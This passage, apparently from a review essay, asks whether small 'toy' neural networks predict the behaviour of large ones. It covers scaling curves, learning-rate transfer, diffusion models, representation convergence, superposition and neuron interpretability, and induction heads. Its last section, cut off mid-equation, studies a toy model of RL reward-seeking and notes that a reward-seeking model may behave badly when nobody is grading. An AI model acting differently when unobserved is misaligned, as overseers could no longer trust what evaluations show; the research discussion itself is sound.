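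The transformers covered only an eightfold range of sizes, and each learning-rate schedule has its own curve. This data collapse is more like a comparison between small and large lattices of the same model than like Guggenheim's, which covered eight different substances.

### What breaks the collapse, and what changes the exponent

The runs with a constant learning rate fit a simple formula. If t is the amount of training data and p is the number of parameters, both in suitable units, then

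L = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

For a fixed amount of compute, the loss is lowest when μ t^(−μ) = ν p^(−ν). The ratio of the two terms is then the same at every size, so dividing the reducible loss by its final value removes the dependence on size. If μ and ν are both 0.5, for example, every network's reducible loss a quarter of the way through training is 1.5 times its final value.

In this example, the optimal amount of data grows in proportion to p. If it grows as p^1.2 instead, the ratio for a network eight times as large as the smallest falls from 1.5 to 1.45, but the network's final reducible loss is only about 0.5 per cent above the best achievable with the same compute. The collapse is therefore a more sensitive test of good scaling than the final loss.

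Qiu and colleagues found the same sensitivity in experiments. They raised the exponent that links the amount of data to network size for the chess networks from its estimated optimum of 1.02 to 1.2, and the larger networks' curves shifted downward. When they gave fully connected networks of every width the same learning rate, the curves did not collapse, even among small networks whose final losses were almost identical.

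The formula also shows which changes alter the scaling exponent and which only shift the curve. Compute is proportional to tp, so the best possible exponent is b = μν/(μ + ν), or 0.25 in the example. Training every network for twice the optimal time raises the loss by a constant factor and leaves b unchanged. Letting the data grow as p^1.2 lowers b to 0.227 for large networks, so the ratio of the loss to its optimal value keeps growing with scale.

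Changes to the architecture are harder to classify. Joel Hestness and colleagues reported in 2017 that better architectures shifted the scaling curve without changing its exponent, and many theorists have since attributed the exponents mainly to the data. Simon and colleagues cite newer work suggesting that the architecture and the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights) may also affect the exponents. If so, scaling exponents are less universal than the critical exponents of a magnet.

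### Tuning large networks with small ones

A learning rate that works well for a narrow network is usually too high for a wide one. Adam, a standard optimizer, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. In a hidden unit with n inputs, the changes to the n weights tend to push the weighted sum in the same direction, so the sum moves by about n times the learning rate. Scaling the learning rate in inverse proportion to the width keeps this movement constant. For example, a rate of 0.004 at width 256 corresponds to 0.00025 at width 4,096.

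The maximal update parameterization, or μP, extends this reasoning to every layer and to the starting weights, so that networks of any width keep learning features. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment with transformers of several widths. With the usual parameterization, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider, but under μP it hardly changes. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues tuned a network of 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion, which outperformed the published results for a GPT-3 model of the same size.

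This is the clearest case of small networks reliably standing in for large ones, because the quantity is specific, a calculated rule matches the two systems, and anyone can check the result on the large network. In renormalization terms, the effect of a fixed learning rate grows with width, so engineers have to tune the learning rate, as experimenters tune the temperature of a magnet.

However, only the best settings transfer. The small network has a higher loss, and the method does not require it to learn the same features as the large one. The theory is also incomplete. It describes networks of unlimited width, but Simon and colleagues note that the width of practical networks is much smaller than the size of their data sets. The method works because the best settings stabilize quickly as width grows, and researchers have only begun to explain why.

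### Different networks, the same pictures

Two networks with the same loss could still have learned different things. Diffusion models, which generate images, allow a direct test of this. During training, a diffusion model receives pictures with random noise added and learns to estimate the clean originals. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. If the steps add no further randomness, the starting noise determines the picture.

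Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, compared seven diffusion models trained on the same collection of small photographs. The models differed in architecture, training procedure and sampling method. The group gave them the same starting noise and compared the resulting images with a copy-detection program. Even for the two least similar models, about 70 per cent of the image pairs passed a strict similarity threshold. Two older kinds of image generator, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, did not agree in this way.

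The models agree because they have the same target. The best possible estimate of a clean picture is the average of all pictures that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability. The data determine this average, so any two models that come close to it must also come close to each other. The older generators have no unique target, because rotating the space of starting noise gives an equally good generator that turns each noise pattern into a different picture.

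Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, found that models agree even when they share no training pictures. They split a collection of faces into two sets of 30,000 and trained separate models on each. Given the same noise, the models produced pictures that were closer to each other than to any training picture.

Much of this agreement comes from very simple statistics. A linear model that uses only the mean and covariance of the pictures generates visibly similar faces. If the noise has variance σ², this model keeps a fraction λ/(λ + σ²) of the signal along a direction in which the pictures have variance λ. The formula has the same form as the one for learnable modes in the previous section. With limited data, a larger value κ takes the place of σ², and the disagreement between models trained on different sets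 is proportional to

λ / (λ + κ)²

This is largest when λ equals κ and about 25 times smaller when λ is 100 times κ. The models therefore differ most on patterns at the border between signal and noise.

When Wang and colleagues deliberately split the data so that the two halves had different means or variances, the models agreed much less, which is good evidence that the agreement depends on shared statistics. The linear model does not explain all of the agreement. Pictures closer to its prediction were more consistent between the two halves, but the correlation was only 0.24, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation.

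The agreement also has limits. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) compared two models trained on separate sets of 100,000 portraits. The models produced similar faces from heavy noise but diverged when given portraits with only a little noise, where fine detail matters. With just 1,000 training portraits, *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) found that slight changes to the architecture determined whether a model copied its training pictures or generated new ones. When Zhang and colleagues used their models to fill in missing parts of pictures, models with the same type of architecture still agreed, but agreement between types dropped noticeably.

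### Do vision and language models converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a much broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, and found that the better a language model was, the more its representations of the captions resembled the vision models' representations of the pictures.

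Researchers can't compare the activations of two models directly, because the dimensions of one don't correspond to those of the other. They instead compare how each model relates the inputs to one another. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a global measure, uses the similarities between all pairs of inputs. Mutual nearest neighbours, a local measure, counts how many of the ten inputs closest to a given input are the same in both models.

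Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike, partly because their representations are wider. For representations that consist of independent random numbers, the usual CKA score is roughly d/(n + d) rather than zero, where d is the width and n is the number of inputs. In their comparisons d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8, so the formula gives scores from 0.16 to 0.89. The effect on real representations is smaller because they vary mostly along fewer directions. The corresponding score for nearest neighbours is only about 1 per cent at any width, because two random sets of ten neighbours out of 1,023 rarely overlap.

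Another reason is that deeper models have more chances of a good match by luck, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each picture was paired with the wrong text. They recalculated the best match after each of many shuffles and counted only similarity above what shuffling usually produced. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured how strongly similarity rose with the language model's performance.

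| Measure | Type | Correlation with performance, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Global | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Global | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Local | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |
| CKNNA | Local | About 0.87 | About 0.87 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the global trend largely disappears, although correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are not negligible. The local trend remains, and they found it again when they compared video models with language models. But it concerns only which inputs are neighbours. When they used a measure sensitive to the distances between neighbours, they found no agreement after the correction. They therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods.

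Even this interpretation is uncertain. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local and global measures differ in more than scale, because nearest-neighbour scores ignore exact distances while the global measures use them. The contrast in the table might therefore mean that the ordering of similarities matches across networks at every scale but their magnitudes differ.

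In physics, a critical exponent has the same value however it is measured, and theory can often predict that value. Neither is true of a similarity score. A high score is good evidence that two models have something in common, but we can't infer from it which findings about one model will hold for the other.

### Shared algorithms on algebra tasks

Small algebra tasks allow a stricter comparison, because researchers can work out a network's whole algorithm. In modular addition, a network can place each number on a circle and add angles. Suppose it multiplies all angles by a whole number f, called a frequency. For inputs a and b and modulus n, it can then give each possible answer c the score

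Σ cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

where the sum runs over the frequencies it uses. The correct answer makes every cosine equal to 1. With n = 59 and only the frequency 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.994, so a small error would change the result. If the network also uses the frequency 8, the correct answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer 1.68.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) generalized this algorithm to other groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network represents each operation as a matrix, multiplies two matrices, and selects the operation whose matrix matches the product. They trained networks of two architectures on seven groups and concluded that all the networks used this method.

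However, the networks did not all use the same matrices. A group generally has several basic sets of matrices, called irreducible representations. In 50 runs on rearrangements of five objects, most networks used two of these sets, but which sets they used, and how many, varied with the random seed. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for the weak form of feature universality and against the strong form.

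This variation is expected for modular addition with a prime modulus, because multiplying every number by the same constant turns one frequency into another without changing the task. No frequency is better than the rest. Similarly, a cooling magnet ends up pointing up or down by chance. The variation on rearrangements is stronger evidence against the strong form, because the available representations differ in size and no relabelling makes them all equivalent.

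Researchers also disagreed about which algorithm the networks learned. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, analyzed networks trained on the same task and described a different method, based on smaller groups contained within the full one. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found structure in the weights that both teams had missed, which partly reconciles their accounts.

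Wu and colleagues also tested their explanation unusually strictly, by turning it into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a given network and runs three times faster than trying every input. For rearrangements of five objects, the program guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for only 45 per cent of the networks, even though the networks are tiny. The researchers could not obtain any useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone.

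The dispute over modular addition has narrowed. *On the geometry and topology of representations* trained 703 networks of each of four designs. In three designs, including the two that Zhong and colleagues had thought used unrelated circuits, the first layer usually arranged the input pairs in a flat disc. In the fourth, which keeps the two inputs separate, it arranged them on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The disc is a projection of the torus, so the paper counts both as versions of one solution. This is reasonable if the question is how networks add, but a researcher who expected a disc in the fourth design would have been wrong.

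*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only as the logarithm of the modulus, so squaring the modulus should roughly double the number of frequencies. Networks of several designs followed this prediction closely. The exception is a network with one hidden layer and no trainable encoding of its inputs, which uses every available frequency, or 29 for a modulus of 59. Adding a layer is enough to change this, so depth matters here.

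### Renormalization or convergent evolution?

Simon and colleagues use regularities like these to argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is possible. They point out that different architectures often perform equally well given the same compute and data, that many kinds of images and sounds share statistical properties, and that trained networks develop similar representations. They argue that behaviour shared by many different systems should depend mainly on what those systems have in common, so explaining it should be simpler than fully describing any one of them. Fisher made a similar inference about magnets and fluids in 1964, and later theory confirmed it.

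They compare this universality with both renormalization and convergent evolution, in which species that "solve similar problems" tend to "find similar solutions". The two comparisons have different implications for toy models. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to swim fast, but sharks have gills and dolphins have lungs. Their resemblance extends only to features for which the shared problem has one best solution.

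Most of the evidence about what networks learn fits convergent evolution better than renormalization. Diffusion models give similar results because their data determine a single best answer, and the results are less similar when the data have different statistics. Networks that add numbers learn different frequencies because many frequencies work equally well. The loss curves and the transfer of learning rates are closer to renormalization, since both depend on how a network's behaviour changes with scale. If convergent evolution is the right comparison for learned features, a small network trained on clock arithmetic gives little reason to expect the same features in a language model, which is trained on a different problem.

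Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how widely representations converge, and they list finding their "representation universality classes" as an open problem. They also expect a theory of realistic networks to fail in many "small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases". Modular addition, the standard toy task, is an example. Many trained classifiers show neural collapse, in which the final layer places the classes as far apart as possible in a symmetric arrangement. This is one of the best-known regularities of larger classifiers, and for 59 classes it takes 58 dimensions. But *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that networks trained on modular addition consistently arrange the answers around a circle in two dimensions instead.

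### Which quantities agree

| Quantity | What researchers varied | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled loss curve | Network size | Agreement within seed-to-seed noise | Each learning-rate schedule has its own curve |
| Best learning rate under μP | Width | Nearly constant | Theory covers only very wide networks |
| Picture generated from given noise | Architecture, training data | Mostly very similar | Fine detail and small data sets |
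| Nearest neighbours among inputs | Architecture, pictures or text | Agreement grows with performance | Distances do not agree |
| Algorithm for an algebra task | Random seed, architecture | Same general method | Frequencies and representations vary |

The agreement is most precise in the first two rows, which concern the loss and a setting chosen to minimize it. The loss is an average over a huge number of predictions, and the similarity scores are averages over many inputs. Simon and colleagues observe that the most regular quantities in deep learning are usually aggregates like these, as in physics.

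Two models can have almost the same average loss and still differ greatly on rare inputs. Suppose two language models behave identically except on one word in a million, where one gives the correct word a probability of 0.5 and the other a probability of 0.0001. The loss on that word differs by 8.5, but the average loss differs by less than 0.00001, so their loss curves would look the same even if the rare case were the one that mattered for safety.

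## Toy-model predictions checked in large language models

A similar loss does not guarantee a similar mechanism, so a researcher who finds a mechanism in a small network has to look inside a large one to see whether it is there too. Researchers have done this for several toy models. The longest dispute is over a 2022 model of how a network might store more concepts than it has dimensions, and over whether this makes its individual neurons unreadable.

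### Two features in one dimension

Some neurons, called polysemantic, respond to seemingly unrelated things. One in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied a possible cause, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

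Their toy network squeezes n numbers, the features, into a smaller set of m numbers and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature x_i is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Column i of the matrix W is the direction in which the network stores feature i. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the squared errors, weighted by each feature's importance. The data are artificial because nobody had a list of the true features of a real network.

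Two features and one dimension are enough to show the effect. Suppose both features are equally important and each is active (not zero) with probability p. The network can dedicate its one dimension to the first feature and always guess the average, p/2, for the second. The expected loss is then

p/3 − p²/4

Alternatively, it can store the difference h = x₁ − x₂ and rebuild the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If both are active, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values, and the expected loss is

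p²/3

| Probability p that a feature is active | Loss with a dedicated dimension | Loss with overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.57 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Overlap is better when p is below 4/7. If the second feature matters a tenth as much as the first, the threshold drops to 0.16. Without the ReLU, an active first feature would also produce a negative value for the second, and overlap would never beat a dedicated dimension.

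Elhage and colleagues found the same change in larger cases. With five features in two dimensions, when all the features were common, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rare enough, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with value 1 adds 0.31 to each neighbour's output, and a negative bias b removes most of this. With 20 features in five dimensions, the least important features began to overlap first. With 80 features in 20 dimensions, the result looked like a rescaled copy of the 20-feature result.

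That similarity is some evidence that size does not matter, but it only compares a toy model with a larger toy model. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". In the two-feature example, the best arrangement also changes abruptly where the two losses cross, as in a first-order transition such as boiling. Universality seldom helps with first-order transitions.

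### From the toy model to sparse autoencoders

*Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity* quotes a passage in which Elhage and colleagues propose, as their best validation, checking the toy model's predictions against observations of polysemantic neurons. This is a weak test because those observations had inspired the model. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. If a network stores two features in two neurons as their sum and their difference, each neuron responds to both features, even though each feature could have its own neuron. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition in a glossary of the field.

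The hypothesis was attractive anyway because it suggested a remedy. If neurons represent many features in superposition but few features are active at once, a second network might be able to separate them. In research on language models, which are usually transformers, "neuron" usually means a hidden unit of an MLP block. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this list twice, first through an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then through an MLP block, a small network with one hidden layer that works on each token separately.

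A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is such a network. Researchers train it on the activations x of the first network, from which it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b₁) + b₂)

and then rebuilds x from f. The list f is much longer than x, and training keeps most of its entries at zero. The toy model squeezes many sparse features into few dimensions, and an SAE tries to reverse this. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, researchers at Anthropic (2023) split the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features. Many of these had a recognizable subject, such as Hebrew text or DNA sequences.

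Interpretable SAE features do not prove that the network had superposed them. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and the features scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained transformers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists practical drawbacks of SAEs: they reconstruct activations imperfectly and leave an error that nobody can interpret, they sometimes split one concept into several features, and they require extra computation to follow a model through training. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's team reported that SAE features were worse than simple linear classifiers at detecting harmful requests of an unfamiliar kind, and gave SAEs a lower priority.

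### Neurons as compact as SAE features

Arora and colleagues asked whether SAEs were needed to trace how a model produces an answer. They tested the language model Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the neurons by their effect on this preference. They then kept the highest-ranked neurons, set the others to their average values, and tested the model on 40 new pairs.

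About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons preserved almost the whole preference, and disabling them removed almost all of it. Circuits made of SAE features were similar in size.

Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because researchers used the output of the MLP block, after its last matrix has mixed the neurons together. Circuits of neurons measured before that matrix were about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

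Verb agreement is a simple behaviour, and the neurons in a small circuit can still have many other functions. Arora and colleagues also examined prompts that name a city and ask for the capital of its state. Small groups of neurons encoded the step from the city to the state, and changing their activity changed the answer. This is better evidence that neurons are readable, but it comes from one task.

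### An image network with the same size and data

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are readable and that researchers had misinterpreted the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of that evidence and co-wrote *Zoom In*, which introduced it.

The best test used InceptionV1, an older image network with almost no neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret. The superposition account attributes this to the network having too few neurons for all its concepts. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, but kept its size and training data the same. Afterwards, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the original layer hard to interpret, the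 retrained layer should have been hard to interpret too.

Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small networks grouped related things rather than unrelated ones. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in larger networks separate neurons responded to particular kinds.

The basic version of the toy model could not have shown related features overlapping, because its features were independent of one another. In real photographs, all cars have wheels and windows, and a neuron can usefully respond to what they share. When Elhage and colleagues also tried correlated features, some pairs merged into one direction. The assumption of independence was already open to doubt in 2022, but how much depended on it became clear only with networks trained on real pictures.

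The evidence for language models is less direct. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations in Qwen3-32B separately, as two "poles", and estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Many responses that seem unrelated developed from one another. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy".

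These estimates are preliminary, and Cammarata warns that they depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the count includes. For example, a neuron that responds to the Titanic also responds weakly to steam engines and other voyages. In 2023 an automated project at OpenAI judged only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and definitions have changed since then, so the difference does not measure how much more readable neurons have become.

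### Weak activations

Earlier work had already given reason to suspect that superposition occurs in weak activations. In 2022 Anthropic tried to make neurons easier to interpret with a new activation function called SoLU, but it hurt performance until the researchers added a normalization step. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, they came to believe that this step helped partly because it let superposition back in through small activations. A study of only strong activations could therefore miss superposition.

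*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, tests how much the weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. For each token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the selected experts to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9 per cent.

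They call this effect modest, but it is not negligible. If a model's loss scales as compute to the power −0.05, lowering the loss by 2.9 per cent takes at least 1.8 times as much compute.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons and used them to predict when the neurons fire. A judge model distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because even a vague description such as "American geography" would rule out most of it. In a harder test, they simulated a neuron's strong activations token by token from its description alone. After the neuron had been switched off, the simulations achieved 73 per cent of the possible repair. Most neurons had one dominant role, but some were polysemantic.

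### Larger models need more neurons

The figure of 92.2 per cent comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent.

In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed grew about twentyfold. The last column of the table gives the exponent that would produce each family's rise if this number grew as a power of model size.

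| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times | 0.57 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times | 0.44 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times | 0.25 |

Each family's power comes from only two models, but the powers differ too much between families to suggest a shared scaling exponent, so one could not predict the rise in Gemma by measuring a small Granite model.

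The team also found that Tigges and colleagues' procedure leaves about 18 per cent of the active neurons in place, not 7.8 per cent, because it removes none from an expert that handles every token. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens.

These results weaken the claim that a few neurons account for nearly all of the computation, and they imply that tracing a large model's full computation will be laborious. They do not show that neurons mix unrelated concepts, because a larger model might use a larger number of readable neurons for each token. inneratom-ai has announced a separate study to test Cammarata's 90 per cent estimate.

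### What a neuron contributes

Most earlier work judged a neuron by the inputs that make it fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what a neuron adds to the residual stream, which is always the same vector multiplied by the neuron's activation. A neuron that represented two unrelated concepts should therefore tend to add both whenever it fires.

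Shone and Dunlap found this in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. Its inputs make it look polysemantic, but it contributes the word "John" in both cases. The method translates a neuron's output into words, so it may miss contributions that no word expresses.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) reports the opposite for several language models. Even the neurons most strongly associated with one concept responded to others, though different concepts usually produced different levels of activation, with little overlap. A neuron can respond to several concepts and still have a single effect, so part of the disagreement is about what to measure.

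In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to change models' behaviour and to detect harmful text. Steering with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, but neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For at least some purposes, neurons can therefore replace the learned features that seemed necessary because of the toy model.

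### Where the compression happens

Even if neurons are mostly readable, superposition may still occur elsewhere. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that well-trained transformers working near full capacity compress features in the residual stream, not in the neurons.

Compression is more necessary in the residual stream, which in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions and receives output from all 459,000 neurons, or 112 per dimension. Linsefors also thinks superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical overlap of 1/64. If 100 features are active at equal strength along such directions, together they change the reading of any other feature by about 0.16 of its full value. A network can tolerate this noise more easily in one place than at every step. Linsefors also cites a method that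 split a network's weights into separate components and found fewer active components than neurons.

The toy model's formula supports this view. The compressed layer h has no activation function, and rotating all the stored directions together leaves the output unchanged. The model therefore makes no prediction about what a single unit of h responds to. The residual stream has the same property, but MLP neurons do not, because each passes through its own activation function. Elhage and colleagues noted that superposition could occur in layers of this kind and trained versions that calculate while in superposition. Still, it was possible to tell from the formula in 2022 that the basic model was a poor guide to neurons.

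Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, take the older view that neurons are polysemantic. But they describe a problem that would remain even if neurons were perfectly readable. All features communicate through the narrow residual stream, so two features that never occur together can still appear strongly connected. An earlier note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal, presented a new toy model built to reproduce such effects. Like the first toy model, it was therefore fitted to existing observations.

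Some researchers had long thought that the broad claim needed no toy model. A commenter in the discussion *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition* argued that, even without looking at any model, we should expect a residual stream to represent more things than it has dimensions. But the commenter saw no strong evidence for more specific claims about large models. This still seems true of the toy model's geometric predictions, such as features arranged in pentagons.

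### Features that are not directions

The toy model and SAEs also both assume that every feature is a direction, and that a feature gets stronger further along its direction. Chris Olah wrote in a 2024 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread that if this assumption failed, it would be "back to the drawing board".

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found clear exceptions to that hypothesis. Hewitt trained a single vector to add to a language model's activations, and the model performed any of four different tasks depending on how much of the vector was added. Two other vectors each made the model perform their own task, but adding their sum made it perform an unrelated one.

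These lists show that a model can respond to "more of the same direction" with something quite different. Hewitt searched for them deliberately, so they don't indicate how often this happens in normal use. The toy model could not have revealed this behaviour, because its data and formula are both built on the assumption that features add up.

### Nanda's doubts and the change of priorities

Neel Nanda's published doubts are instead about which research is worth doing. In December 2025, ten months before Cammarata's essay, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had made a "strategic pivot" away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". The team would work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress on them. That choice would remain reasonable even if most neurons proved readable.

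Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar choice. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (3 December 2026) explained that the team was focusing less on fully decomposing models and more on immediate safety work. The neuron results of the previous two months had not reversed that trend.

### Induction heads

Another toy model gave a more specific prediction, and much of it held. In 2021 Elhage, Nanda and colleagues analyzed transformers with two layers and no MLP blocks. The attention blocks in a transformer contain attention heads, which select which earlier tokens to take information from. The researchers found that some of these heads, called induction heads, continue repeated text. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" and "Harry" appears again, an induction head predicts "Potter".

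A head in the first layer records, at each token, which token came before it. When "Harry" appears again, a head in the second layer attends to the earlier "Potter", whose recorded predecessor is "Harry", and makes "Potter" more probable as the next token. A one-layer transformer cannot do this, because its heads read the entry for "Potter" before it contains any information about "Harry".

The researchers could tell from the mechanism that the second layer was the toy model's essential feature. Every large language model has at least two layers, and ordinary text constantly repeats names and phrases, so they had good reason to expect induction heads in large models. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues found them in transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. The heads formed during a short period early in training, just as the models became much better at using earlier text.

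Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might also be the main mechanism by which large models learn a task from examples in a prompt. They had tested this in small models by disabling heads, but for large models the evidence was mostly that induction heads formed at about the same time in training as this ability improved. In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt disabled different kinds of heads in twelve language models. They found that learning from examples, especially in larger models, depended mainly on function-vector heads, which encode the task as a whole. Many of these heads started as induction heads and changed roles later in training.

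The two-layer model correctly predicted a mechanism in large language models, but not how important it would be. Analyzing the two-layer model could not have shown this, because it was too small to develop the alternative mechanism.

### Clock arithmetic

The trigonometric method for modular addition, which adds angles on circles, also reappeared in language models, in a modified form. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues had found it in a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, which combines the angles with identities such as

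cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

The most direct counterpart in language is the calendar, since the days of the week repeat after seven and the months after twelve. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B arrange both on circles. When they changed a model's position on the circle, it gave different answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. The toy model and the language models share the feature that matters, a repeating task. A researcher could have guessed from this that the language models would use circles, although they could instead have memorized all 49 combinations of days.

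Ordinary addition does not wrap around, so a circle alone cannot represent the numbers. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied how three language models add numbers up to 99. The models represented each number by its size and by its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the size distinguishes numbers that share a last digit, such as 15 and 95.

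In the toy model, no frequency is better than the rest, but in language models decimal notation favours certain periods. This breaks the symmetry between frequencies, much as a crystal can favour one axis in a magnet. The toy model had no decimal digits, so nobody could have used it to predict which periods would be favoured, but someone who noticed the symmetry could have expected numbers in real text to break it.

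Researchers still disagree about how closely the rest of the calculation follows the toy model. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models combine angles as the small transformer does. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied similar models and instead found many neurons that follow simple rules, such as responding when a result falls within a certain range. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path approximated the sum, while another looked up the last digit of a sum of numbers ending in 6 and 9.

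In 2024 Tianyi Zhou and colleagues compared language models pretrained on general text with models trained from scratch on addition. Only the pretrained models used circles with short periods, and they were more accurate. Networks of the same design can therefore learn different methods for the same task, depending on their training.

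## What alignment toy models lack, and what can stand in for it

Many of the toy models in alignment research are small systems that misbehave. Researchers use them because they can repeat the training, vary the conditions and watch the misbehaviour develop, which is expensive with a commercial model. But they usually want to know how a large model will behave. Applying the four requirements for a universality argument to one such toy shows how much of the inference from the toy to a large model still lacks support.

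### A toy model of reward-seeking

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. The essay *Physics of RL* examines when this produces a reward-seeker, a model that habitually reasons about how to obtain reward and acts accordingly. A model can also score well without considering the grader. The difference matters because a model that behaves well only for reward may behave badly when nobody is grading.

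The essay reduces training to a few numbers for each environment (a set of tasks with its own grading). They are the share of attempts that involve reward-seeking, the model's skill when it reasons this way, and its skill when it does not. The following version is simpler than the essay's own equations but shows the main effect. Let p be the share of reward-seeking attempts, x their average score and y the average score of the rest. If training adjusts the log-odds of p, ln(p/(1 − p)), in the direction that raises the overall average, the log-odds change at the rate

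a (x − y) p (1 − p)

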